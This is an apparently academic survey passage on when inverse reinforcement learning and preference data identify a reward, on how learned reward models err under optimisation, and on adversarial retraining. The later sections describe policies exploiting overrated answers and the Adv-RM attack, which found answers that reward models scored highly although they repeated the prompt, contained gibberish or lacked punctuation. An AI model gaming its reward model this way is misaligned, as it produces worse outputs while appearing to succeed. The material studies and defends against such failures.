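Each side is a change to the reward table that can't be detected from one expert's behaviour, so a solution is a change that can't be detected from either expert's behaviour. Constant functions always give a solution. If w₁ is c everywhere and w₂ is c(1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂) everywhere, every reward rises by the same amount. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if, in every solution, at least one of w₁ and w₂ is constant. They prove that if a single reward explains both experts' policies in such a pair, the policies determine that reward up to an added constant.

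The definition is hard to check as it stands. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it is equivalent to a condition on the rank of a matrix, which a computer can check directly. Write T₁(a) for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a in the first environment, T₂(a) for the same in the second, and I for the identity matrix. For each action, put two blocks side by side,

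[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

and stack the results for all the actions. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. It has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown, and the gap between 2|S| and the rank is the number of independent changes that neither expert's behaviour reveals. The added constant always accounts for one of them. For three experts the required rank is 3|S| − 1, and the pattern continues.

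### The two-state environment

In this example, the first expert acts in the original environment with a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the left-hand side of each equation, then the right-hand side for three choices of second expert.

| State, action | First expert | Same again | Discount factor 0.5 | A's actions swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, stay | 0.1 w₁(A) | 0.1 w₂(A) | 0.5 w₂(A) | w₂(A) − 0.9 w₂(B) |
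| A, switch | w₁(A) − 0.9 w₁(B) | w₂(A) − 0.9 w₂(B) | w₂(A) − 0.5 w₂(B) | 0.1 w₂(A) |
| B, stay | 0.1 w₁(B) | 0.1 w₂(B) | 0.5 w₂(B) | 0.1 w₂(B) |
| B, switch | w₁(B) − 0.9 w₁(A) | w₂(B) − 0.9 w₂(A) | w₂(B) − 0.5 w₂(A) | w₂(B) − 0.9 w₂(A) |

If the second expert repeats the first, the "stay" rows give w₂ = w₁ and the "switch" rows add no new constraint. Both w₁(A) and w₁(B) remain free, so the rank is 4 − 2 = 2.

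With a discount factor of 0.5, the "stay" rows give w₂(A) = 0.2 w₁(A) and w₂(B) = 0.2 w₁(B). Putting these into the row for switching out of A gives

w₁(A) − 0.9 w₁(B) = 0.2 w₁(A) − 0.1 w₁(B)

and therefore 0.8 w₁(A) = 0.8 w₁(B). Only the constant is left, so the rank is 3, the required 2|S| − 1.

When A's actions are swapped, the rows for B give w₂(B) = w₁(B) and then w₂(A) = w₁(A). The row for staying in A becomes 0.1 w₁(A) = w₁(A) − 0.9 w₁(B), so w₁(A) = w₁(B) again, and the rank is 3.

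The observer can now compute the reward up to a constant. The logarithms of the first expert's action probabilities, in the order of the table, are −1.09, −0.41, −0.17 and −1.86. For the expert with a discount factor of 0.5, they are −0.88, −0.53, −0.23 and −1.58. Solving the full equations gives v₁(B) − v₁(A) = 0.76. With v₁(A) set to zero, the formula gives rewards of −1.09, −1.09, −0.09 and −1.09. Adding 1.09 to each gives the true reward of 0, 0, 1 and 0, but the observer can't determine that constant from the data. Cao and colleagues note that determining it would require directly observing the reward or the value in at least one state. The constant can matter in an environment with an exit.

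A second environment can look different from the first and still not shrink the equivalence class. Suppose that every action fails half the time, leaving the agent where it is, and that the second expert has a discount factor of 18/19, or about 0.947. Then w₂ = 1.9 w₁ solves all four equations for any w₁, and the rank is 2. The second expert's higher discount factor exactly offsets the slower environment, so she faces the same trade-off between present and future as the first expert. If her discount factor were 0.9, like the first expert's, the rank would be 3.

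The rank also doesn't measure how much data the learner needs. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 give rank 3 as well, though the two experts would behave almost identically.

### Changing only the discount factor

If the two experts act in the same dynamics, the equations rearrange to

w₁ − w₂ = T(a) (γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) for every action a

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the right-hand side doesn't either. The function u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ therefore has the same expected value after one step whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, u is some constant c, w₁ − w₂ is also c, and solving the two equations shows that w₁ and w₂ are both constant. Rolland and colleagues express this condition as a requirement that the differences T(a₁) − T(a), stacked for all the other actions a, have rank |S| − 1. In the two-state environment, the only difference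 has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it has the required rank of 1.

A knight on a chessboard fails this test because every move takes it to a square of the other colour. From any given square, the function that is 1 on white squares and 0 on black ones therefore has the same value after every available move.

Rolland and colleagues give a less obvious failure, with three states and two actions. The actions move probability between states 1 and 2 but do not affect the chance of entering state 3 on the next step, which is 0.3 from state 1 and 0.2 from state 2. Because these chances differ, an action does affect the chance of entering state 3 two steps later. Two experts with different discount factors give rank 4, one short of the required 5. Adding a third expert with another discount factor gives rank 8, which is the required 3|S| − 1, so three experts are enough to identify the reward up to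 a constant.

The condition always holds in continuous problems where the next state depends linearly on the action, with Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors are enough in this case.

### What no number of experts can reveal

Many environments contain something the agent observes but can't influence, such as the weather or a market shock. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its own previous value. They prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the reward, even up to a constant, if every expert's environment contains such a variable. The result holds even if the variable's transition probabilities differ between environments and the variable affects everything else in them.

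Adding 100 to the reward for every action taken in the rain raises the agent's expected return by an amount that depends on today's weather and the forecast, but not on anything the agent does. Every policy gains the same amount, whatever the discount factor, so no expert behaves differently. We can therefore add a different constant for each value of a variable the agent can't influence without changing the expert's behaviour. The colour of a chess knight's square is another such variable, since it changes on every move regardless of where the knight goes.

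This ambiguity is harmless as long as the planner can't influence the variable either, but it becomes dangerous when the planner has more power than the experts had. For example, a trading program could learn its reward from investors too small to affect prices. It couldn't tell from their trades whether they like high prices for their own sake. If a fund large enough to move the market then used the program, it might push prices towards whatever level happened to have the highest learned reward.

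### What the proofs take for granted

These theorems assume a reward table with one number for each state and action. In a single environment this loses nothing, because the learner can average over next states. But if the reward may depend on the next state and the dynamics change, the results depend heavily on this assumption, because shaping defined on full transitions remains undetectable in every environment with the same discount factor. For example, a reward of 9 for moving from A to B by either action, −10 for moving back, and 0 for staying in either state fits the original expert and the one with swapped actions equally well. Swapping the actions revealed the shaping above only because the table assigned the 9 to the action "switch", wherever it led.

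A second discount factor rules out this shaping, but it can't reveal next-state redistribution if the dynamics stay the same. Only a different success rate would expose the robot's false rewards for succeeding and slipping. An action with k possible outcomes has k unknown rewards, and the observer can learn at most one average of them from each environment, so at least k environments are needed. If the reward might depend on the next state, the observer should therefore vary both the dynamics and the discount factor.

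As with a single expert, the scale of the reward can be determined only if the noise in the experts' behaviour is known. Rolland and colleagues extend their results beyond entropy regularisation to a wider class of regularised experts, so the noise can take other forms, but without any noise the scale cannot be determined. For example, Cao and colleagues report that Amin and Singh (2016) and Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) showed that optimal demonstrations in several well-chosen environments determine a reward on states up to its scale and an added constant.

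The observer must also know how each expert discounts the future. Suppose the second expert's discount factor is 0.5 but the observer believes it is 0.6. In the two-state example the equations still have an exact solution, so the observer can't detect the mistake. After adding a constant to make the reward for staying in A zero, the observer gets −0.21 for leaving A, 1.02 for staying in B and 0.23 for leaving B. A larger environment gives more equations than unknowns, so a wrong discount factor may leave them with no solution.

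People may not have a single discount factor, because they seem to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising on the next step costs 16, and the benefit on the step after that is worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home. Someone who sticks to the original plan exercises, someone who doesn't foresee the change of mind buys a membership and wastes it, and someone who does foresee it never buys one. An observer therefore has to know both the discount function and which kind of person is being observed.

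Skalse and Abate study episodes of bounded length in which some action affects the chance of reaching some non-terminal state. They compare two discount functions that give different relative weights to the next step. They prove that for any reward, another reward produces the same behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under the other. Watching a hyperbolic discounter therefore doesn't show what an exponentially discounting planner should do on her behalf. Their theorems cover one expert at a time. The linear system for two experts can't extend these results as it stands, because it relies on Bellman's equation, which doesn't hold for hyperbolic values.

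### Restricting the reward

If new experts are unavailable, the learner can assume that the reward has a simple form, such as a weighted sum of d known features (a firm's sales and investment, for example). Only the d weights are then unknown. Rolland and colleagues add these features to their matrix as d extra columns, with a second set of rows that require the undetected change in reward to be a combination of the features. Two experts then determine the reward exactly if the matrix has rank 2|S| + d. If some combination of the features gives a constant reward, the highest possible rank is 2|S| + d − 1, and the reward can be determined only up to a constant.

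A strong enough restriction on the reward makes the second expert unnecessary. In the two-state environment, suppose only staying in B can carry a reward. Any undetected change w must then leave the other three rewards at zero. For staying in A, this means 0.1 w(A) = 0, and for switching out of A, it means w(A) − 0.9 w(B) = 0. So w is zero in both states, and one expert determines the reward exactly.

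A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition under which one expert then determines the reward up to a constant: for every nonconstant Φ, Φ(s) minus the discounted expected value of Φ at the next state must depend on the action. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the condition for two discount factors, so the knight fails here too. For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues restate the condition in terms of links between states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and the condition holds exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Fu and colleagues had given a similar result for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, but Cao and colleagues found that its conditions are too weak under some interpretations.

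Data can sometimes refute the restriction that rewards depend only on the state. If it held, the log-odds of choosing B over A would be 0.9 [v(B) − v(A)] from either state. In the two-state environment they are 0.69 from A and 1.69 from B, so no state-only reward fits. Had the reward in B been 1 for either action, both log-odds would have been 0.9 and a state-only reward would have fit. But that wouldn't prove the restriction true, because shaped rewards that depend on the action would fit the same data.

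### Deadlines

Data from one expert with a deadline provides some of the variety that would otherwise require several experts. On the last step, her choices depend only on immediate rewards and any known terminal reward. One step earlier, they also depend on the value of the last step.

If the two-state expert has two steps and no final reward, she leaves A half the time on the last step, because both actions there have zero reward, and stays in B 73 per cent of the time. On the first step she leaves A 64 per cent of the time. The log-odds of leaving A are therefore 0.56 higher on the first step than on the last. This increase equals 0.9 times the difference in value between B and A with one step to go, so that difference is 0.62. Together with the last-step probabilities, it determines all four rewards up to a constant.

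Kim, Garg and colleagues published the result for deterministic environments in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. For a given horizon and starting state, they require that the agent could be in any state on the last step, and that different action sequences produce |S| linearly independent patterns of discounted time spent in the states. The knight again fails the first requirement, because the number of moves it has made fixes the colour of its square. In a deterministic environment, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough if the agent can stay put in the starting state and every other state is at most d moves away from it.

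The observer has to watch many short episodes instead of a single long one, and the reward must not change with time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates that if the reward can change, then for any choice of values at every time and state, with zero at the end, exactly one time-varying reward fits the expert's policy. The original ambiguity therefore returns, with one free number for each state at each time before the end. The paper uses assumptions about sparsity and rank to narrow the choice.

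### Combining kinds of data

A reward that fits two data sources must lie in both equivalence classes. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, combining the sources is therefore strictly less ambiguous than using either alone if each can separate some pair of rewards that the other can't.

In the two-state environment, the softmax expert's demonstrations and a perfect annotator's comparisons of fragments together determine the entire reward, including its scale and constant, although neither does so alone. The demonstrations leave v(A) and v(B) free. The annotator is indifferent between staying in A for one step and for two, so the reward for staying in A must be zero. She is also indifferent between this step and switching out of A or leaving B, so those rewards are zero too. Her answers show that staying in B has a positive reward x, but not how large x is. In the demonstrations, the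 log-odds of staying in B exceed the log-odds of switching out of A by x, because the value of the future is the same in both and cancels. Therefore x = 1.69 − 0.69 = 1.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of feedback from a perfect teacher when the reward is linear in known features. With unlimited data, comparisons between any two trajectories leave a smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. But with only five queries in one of the paper's gridworlds, demonstrations left the smallest set. One demonstration implies that the chosen trajectory is better than many alternatives, while a comparison ranks only two trajectories.

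They also prove that unlimited feedback of all these kinds in one environment can leave ambiguity that feedback in a second environment removes. The teacher's preferences depend only on the differences in features between the trajectories an environment allows. A change in the weights that is perpendicular to all those differences has no effect on preferences in the first environment, but it can reverse a preference in a second environment that allows new differences. In one pair of gridworld layouts, every reward consistent with feedback from the first layout also fitted the second, but some rewards that fitted the second did not fit the first. Adding the second layout to the first would therefore not narrow the set of possible rewards, though adding the first to the second would.

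### Transfer to a third environment

A learner that only needs to behave well in one new environment may not need to know the full reward. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when every reward that fits experts in environments 1 and 2 also gives the right entropy-regularised policy in environment 3. They find that this happens exactly when observing an expert in environment 3 would reveal nothing new about the reward.

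In terms of ranks, let M₁₂ be the matrix for the first two experts and M₁₂₃ the matrix for all three. Transfer is guaranteed if and only if

rank(M₁₂) = rank(M₁₂₃) − |S|

The third expert adds |S| unknowns, the values v₃(s). If the rank also rises by |S|, the number of free directions stays the same, so every reward change that preserves the policies in the first two environments also preserves the policy in the third. If the rank rises by more, some reward fits the first two experts but gives the wrong policy in environment 3.

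For example, the free constants for the weather don't prevent transfer to an environment where the agent still can't influence the weather. A reward table learned in the original two-state environment is also safe to use in the half-speed environment if the planner's discount factor is 18/19, even though the learner has seen only one expert.

A reward learned from two discount factors in the same dynamics is guaranteed to transfer to any third discount factor if some action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. An action that leaves every state unchanged meets this condition because its matrix is the identity. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Rolland and colleagues' three-state environment has no action that meets it, and a reward learned there from two discount factors can fail at a third.

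The condition also applies when the learner chooses the environments in which it observes the expert. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an identifiable subspace for each environment, which contains the directions in which changing the reward changes the expected data. Several environments together identify the sum of their subspaces. If new dynamics depend on directions outside this sum, the paper's error bound includes a bias that more demonstrations from the available environments can't remove. An adversarial search confined to those environments has the same limit, but it can overcome this if it is allowed to add new ones.

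| Added data or assumption | What it can remove | What it leaves | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More data from the same expert and environment | Sampling error | The whole equivalence class | A correct model of the expert |
| An expert with another discount factor, same dynamics | Shaping, if the rank condition holds | A constant; next-state redistribution | The same reward; known noise and discount factors |
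| An expert in other dynamics, same discount factor | Shaping of a state–action table, if the rank condition holds | A constant; all shaping if rewards may depend on the next state | The same reward; known noise, dynamics and discount factor |
| Any number of experts who can't influence some variable | Other ambiguity, depending on the environments | A constant for each value of that variable | The variable evolves independently of everything else |
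| Optimal experts in several well-chosen environments | Most of the ambiguity in a state-only reward | Scale and a constant | No mistakes by the experts |
| A deadline | Shaping, if the agent can reach enough states in enough ways | A constant | A reward that doesn't change with time; a known final payment |
| Known features | Every change that the features can't express | Nothing or a constant, if the rank condition holds | The true reward is a combination of the features |
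| A state-only reward | Every alternative that depends on the action | A constant, if the actions have varied enough effects | The true reward ignores actions |
| A second kind of feedback | Rewards that fit only one of the sources | The overlap of the two equivalence classes | Correct models of both kinds of feedback |

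## Statistical theory of errors that more data can remove

Two experts with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 satisfy the rank condition but behave almost identically, so a learner would have to observe them for a very long time to benefit from the difference. The time needed depends on the information in the data, also called curvature, which measures how strongly the expected data change when the reward moves in a given direction.

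### What one label is worth

Suppose a reward model has one unknown parameter, and raising it by one unit adds k to the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first of two answers. If she prefers the first answer with probability p, her label carries k²p(1 − p) of information. Information adds up over independent labels, and the standard error of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) chooses which answers to show annotators using the version of this formula for many parameters, in which the difference between the two answers' features replaces k.

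Near even odds, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, so each label provides about k²/4 of Fisher information, and n labels give a standard error of about 2/(k√n). A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about 400/k² labels.

| k | What one unit does to a 50% preference | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Raises it to 73% | 400 |
| 0.1 | Raises it to 52.5% | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | Raises it to 50.25% | 4 million |
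| 0 | Nothing | No number is enough |

In theory, more data can remove the error in every row except the last. But a team that can afford 50,000 labels would get a standard error of about 0.9 at k = 0.01, which is too large to be much use when the parameter is around 1.

Even 4 million labels may not be enough at k = 0.01, because changing the parameter by one unit changes the preference probability by only a quarter of a percentage point. If annotators favour the first answer on the screen by that much and the statistical model ignores it, the estimate will be off by one unit however many labels they provide.

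Choosing queries well can help much more than collecting extra labels. Replacing pairs that have k = 0.01 with pairs that have k = 1 cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 10,000. The annotator's choice should also be hard to predict. If the annotator prefers one answer 99.3 per cent of the time, the 400 labels in the first row become about 15,000. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. If k is zero for every pair that anyone could show the annotator, the values of the parameter are observationally equivalent and no choice of query will help.

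### Where the labels fall

With many parameters, each direction in which the reward could change has its own k, and a data set can be rich in some directions and poor in others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. Let x be the difference in features between the two options in a comparison, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the n comparisons. Leaving out a small regularisation term, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

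(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) ≤ C (d + log(1/δ)) / n

where θ holds the true weights, θ̂ the estimated ones, and C depends on how large the rewards can be. The left-hand side is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences, taken over the pairs in the data. The bound therefore guarantees accuracy on pairs like those the annotators saw. If the two answers in every pair had the same length, the estimated weight on length could be anything.

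A policy that simply maximises the estimated reward can do badly even when this bound is small. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four actions, such a policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1. In a simpler example, an annotator compares answers A and B thousands of times, but A and C only once. A's true reward is 1 higher than C's, so there is a 27 per cent chance that she picks C. If she does, maximum likelihood gives C the highest reward the model allows, because C appears in no other comparison. The policy then chooses C, however many more times she compares A and B.

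A pessimistic policy avoids this by scoring each option at the lowest reward still plausible given the data. In the same four-action problem, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Pessimism works if the data cover the good actions well, even if they cover the bad ones poorly. Zhu and colleagues prove that under this kind of coverage, no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

### What a search does to the errors

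Best-of-N sampling is a simple planner that draws N answers from a language model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets a score of 1, while the reward model scores all the others correctly and below 1. The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.001. With this same reward model, best-of-10 returns a worthless answer 1 per cent of the time, best-of-100 about 10 per cent, and best-of-1,000 about 63 per cent.

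Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into theorems. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers. For a policy π, define the coverage coefficient C(π) as the average, over answers drawn from π, of π's probability for the answer divided by the base model's. A policy that always gives an answer the base model gives once in 1,000 tries has a coefficient of 1,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

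average error under π ≤ √( C(π) ε² )

In the example, the right-hand side is √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1 for a policy that always gives the same worthless answer, and the error is exactly 1.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues bound the loss relative to a good policy π* by two terms. The first is proportional to C(π*)/N, up to a logarithm, and falls with N because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second is √(Nε²), which grows with N because more draws also include more overrated answers. They prove that this growth does occur in some problems. Even with the best choice of N, the loss can be as large as ε^(2/3), up to logarithms.

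They also give a pessimistic method that limits how far the score can raise any answer's probability above the base model's. Its loss is at most about √(C(π*) ε²). No method can improve this bound by more than a constant factor, and the bound doesn't weaken as N grows. On a set of school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, but the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall.

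The same arithmetic explains why adversarial training is good at finding such errors. An annotator who labels random answers will see a worthless one about once in 1,000 labels. If she labels the winners of best-of-1,000 sampling instead, she will usually see one within the first two. The search takes more compute, but human labels are usually scarcer.

### When low training error bounds regret

In a task with many steps, a planner can repeat an overrated action and collect the error each time. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues worked out when a low average error on the training data rules out a bad policy in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). They scale regret so that the best possible policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1, and they measure the reward model's error as a fraction of the range of true rewards. They call a distribution D of training data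 safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most ε under D, any policy that is optimal for that model has regret below L.

If D gives every state and action some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. This is sufficient:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability in D) × L

The limit is tight to within a factor of √2, and it is so demanding because of the smallest probability. In the two-state environment starting from A, returns range from 0 to 9 and rewards from 0 to 1. Suppose only one training example in 1,000 shows the agent staying in A. Even for L = 1, which rules out only the worst possible policy, the formula requires an average error below 0.00064.

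Suppose a reward model assigns a reward slightly above 0.9 to staying in A, where the true reward is 0, and is correct everywhere else. Its average error is about 0.0009. The planner calculates that staying in A forever is worth slightly more than 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while going to B is worth 9. It therefore stays in A and earns nothing, which is the worst result any policy could get.

A distribution is unsafe whenever some policy with regret of at least L uses only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Its training data will contain very few harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space, so the reward model can overrate them with almost no increase in its average error. If there are at least 1/ε such bad policies, with no states and actions in common,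 then no distribution is safe, because they can't all have a large share of the data. With ε at 1 per cent, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer would be enough to make every distribution unsafe.

Penalizing drift from the original language model doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that the usual training sequence is still unsafe if, for every prompt, the original model gives some bad answer a low enough probability. They also show that, without the penalty, training is safe exactly when D satisfies a set of linear inequalities, but working out those inequalities requires the true reward.

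These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model could fit the data, but not that training is likely to find one, and neural networks often generalise better than the worst case. Adversarial training also changes D, since each round adds examples of whatever the current planner exploits. The result on a hundred styles suggests that this can take many rounds because the search must either find the styles one after another or find enough of them for the reward model to generalise to the rest.

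The positive theorem also assumes that the average error can become small, which requires a data source that identifies the reward. Demonstrations don't identify it, since the shaped reward with Φ(B) = 10 also fits them perfectly. With equal weight on all four state–action pairs, the shaped reward's average error is 5, five times the range of the true rewards.

### Rewards for states that don't exist

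A planner that uses a learned dynamics model may evaluate the reward in states that the real environment can't produce. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple video game. A spaceship fires at three targets, losing 1 point per shot and gaining 20 for hitting the centre of a target or 10 for hitting it elsewhere. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small window around it. For some pixels of the target, the window is too small to include the approaching bullet, so the model predicts a garbled explosion that never occurs in the game.

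The most useful reward for the garbled picture is 20, because in the real game the ship has just hit the centre of a target. The learner cannot learn this from any amount of ordinary play, because the picture never appears there. Even a correct reward function written by someone who knows the rules will assign the picture no reward, because the function checks for real explosions.

Talvitie's solution is to run the same actions in the game and in the dynamics model, and to train the reward model to predict the game's reward from the dynamics model's picture. He proves that if the game is deterministic and the planner evaluates actions using sequences that don't react to the state, the average error in the planner's T-step values is at most

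Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × average of | R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ) |

where the sum runs over the T steps, sₜ is the real state at step t, and zₜ is the dynamics model's version of it. The bound has no separate term for errors in the dynamics, so a wrong picture does no harm if it gets the right reward. In the experiment, planning failed with the correct reward function. With the reward model trained on the garbled pictures, and a dynamics model trained to recover from its own mistakes, it worked about as well as planning with perfect dynamics.

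Two rewards that differ only on garbled pictures are observationally equivalent if the data come from ordinary play. Running the game and the model side by side provides a new source of data. Asking a person might not work as well, because someone shown the garbled picture could reasonably say that no target was hit. That answer would describe the picture fairly but be the wrong label for the planner. Any adversarial search that generates its queries with a learned dynamics model runs the risk of such mislabeling.

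### Curvature in demonstrations

The calculation for single labels extends to whole demonstrations. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known noise level α. Changing the reward in a direction v adds some amount to each trajectory's total reward. In deterministic dynamics with a fixed starting state, the information about v is 1/α times the variance of that amount across the expert's trajectories. If the amount is the same for every trajectory, as it is for potential shaping here, the variance is zero.

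Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the estimated weights, multiplied by the curvature in each direction, falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. The error in a direction with curvature h therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nh), and a direction with a hundredth of the curvature needs a hundred times as many demonstrations to reach the same error. In deterministic dynamics, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. They also prove that the directions of zero curvature are exactly those that leave the expert's behaviour unchanged. These directions are the same whatever the true reward is, although the true reward affects how quickly the learner can estimate the weights in the other directions.

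Villin and colleagues use this to decide where to watch the expert. The learner has a finite set of environments with different dynamics. In each round it picks one and sees m demonstrations there. Write F(P) for the information matrix of dynamics P, and Fₜ for the sum of these matrices over the first t rounds. Once the learner has enough information in every learnable direction, its estimate θₜ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

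(θₜ − θ)ᵀ Fₜ (θₜ − θ) ≤ ρₜ², where ρₜ² ≈ 40 (d*/m) log( 3 d* t m / (αδ) )

Here d* is an effective number of parameters. When the dynamics are deterministic, it equals α times the number of learnable directions, and randomness can make it larger. The inequality describes an ellipsoid around the estimate that is narrower in directions with more information.

An error in a wide direction matters only if behaviour in some environment depends on it. The information gain of dynamics P measures this:

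gₜ(P) = the largest value of vᵀF(P)v / vᵀFₜv over all learnable directions v

Villin and colleagues prove that a planner using the estimated reward in P loses at most gₜ(P) × ρₜ² compared with the expert. The estimated reward may therefore work badly in environments where the learner has a lot left to discover. After a warm-up, the learner always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain. Suppose it has 100 units of information about one direction and 1 unit about another. An environment that offers 10 more units about the first has a gain of 0.1, while one that offers 1 more unit about the second has a gain of 1. The learner picks the second environment, even though it offers a tenth as much information in total.

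The warm-up is necessary because curvature depends on the unknown reward, so early estimates of the gain can be badly wrong. During this phase the learner visits the environments in turn. The proof requires a very long warm-up, with an information threshold that grows with the fourth power of task length. For a deterministic ten-step task with ten learnable parameters, features of length at most 1 and α = 1, meeting the threshold takes at least 2 million demonstrations at 95 per cent confidence. Villin and colleagues call the threshold conservative, and in their experiments the method did well with 100 demonstrations and no warm-up.

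After the warm-up, the loss in every available environment falls in proportion to 1/(nm), up to logarithmic factors, where nm is the total number of demonstrations. This is faster than the 1/√n rate for the pessimistic policy above because the planner here is entropy-regularised, like the expert. Its policy changes smoothly with the reward, and near the true reward the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the reward error. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. Visiting the environments in turn throughout has a weaker guarantee when they outnumber the learnable directions, since many of the visits may be redundant. If the expert isn't quite optimal or the learner has the wrong α, the loss includes an extra term proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

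For dynamics outside the available set, the bias mentioned in the previous section appears as a second term:

loss ≤ (a term that falls as 1/(nm), up to logarithms) + constant × g⊥(P) × B²

where B is the largest size the weights can have, and g⊥(P) is the greatest curvature P has in directions that have zero curvature in every available environment. In the earlier trading example, a taste for high prices is such a direction, so more demonstrations from small investors shrink the first term and leave the second alone.

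The learner may also have to estimate the new dynamics. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) separate the error in this estimate from the error in the reward. Their guarantee for estimating the dynamics and the reward together requires demonstrations that cover the states and actions a good policy would reach in the new environment.

### Small curvature and zero curvature

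In these theorems, more data shrinks the error along a direction if and only if that direction has some curvature, however slight. At practical budgets, though, the change from errors that shrink to errors that stay is gradual, as the experts with similar discount factors illustrate.

In the two-state environment, suppose the learner already knows exactly how the expert with discount factor 0.9 behaves. Apart from a constant, the learner then only has to estimate the potential Φ(B), with Φ(A) set to zero. If the second expert has a discount factor of 0.5, one unit of potential changes her log-odds of leaving A by about 0.45, and the learner needs about 21 of her choices in A to estimate Φ(B) with a standard error of 1. If her discount factor is 0.89, one unit changes the log-odds by only 0.012, and the same precision takes about 32,000 choices.

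An error of more than 2.5 in the wrong direction makes a planner with a discount factor of 0.5 leave B when it should stay. After 1,000 choices by the second expert, whose discount factor is 0.89, the standard error is about 5.6, so the learned reward causes this mistake about one time in three. After 100,000 choices, the risk is negligible. If the second expert's discount factor were exactly 0.9, more choices would not reduce the risk.

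## Experiments that train reward models on adversarial and actively chosen data

Adversarial searches have repeatedly found inputs that a reward model badly overrates, and retraining on those inputs has removed many of the errors. A person would spot most of these errors at a glance. The evidence on subtler errors is weaker, partly because most of the language-model experiments used another model to judge the final result.

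### Answers on which reward models disagree

For an answer y to a prompt x, the attacking language model in Bukharin and colleagues' method, which they call Adv-RM, earns

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

provided that R₁, the target reward model's score, is above the average for ordinary answers. R₂ is another reward model's score, and λ is between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from answers that the other model scores very low. With equal weights, the attacker can also do well by finding answers that both models score highly, one more so than the other. In one test, equal weights cut its success rate from 93 to 16 per cent.

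The program keeps an answer if the disagreement is about two standard deviations above normal. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement indicates poor quality in a simulation where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human and its scores were treated as the truth. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the true score among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Automatic labels therefore seem reasonable for extreme cases but would be close to guesswork for ordinary ones.

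In the same setting, the attacker targeted an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the larger model's preferences. On every held-out prompt, the attacker found an answer that the target scored above average but whose true score was about two standard deviations below average. Ordinary policy training, run for three times the optimal duration, produced such answers on only about 1 per cent of prompts.

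The attack also worked on three public reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four people compared the attacker's answers with ordinary answers that the reward model had scored lower, and judged the attacker's answer worse in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of cases respectively. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the middle one to long answers with gibberish in them, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

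Bukharin and colleagues tested whether retraining helps by training 8-billion-parameter reward models on an existing preference data set, with and without adversarial pairs, and then training language models against them. With the adversarial pairs, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps, but its peak performance changed much less. In the simulated setting, adversarial training raised the best true score only slightly and mostly prevented the later decline. One would expect this pattern if the extra data correct errors that a policy reaches only after drifting far.

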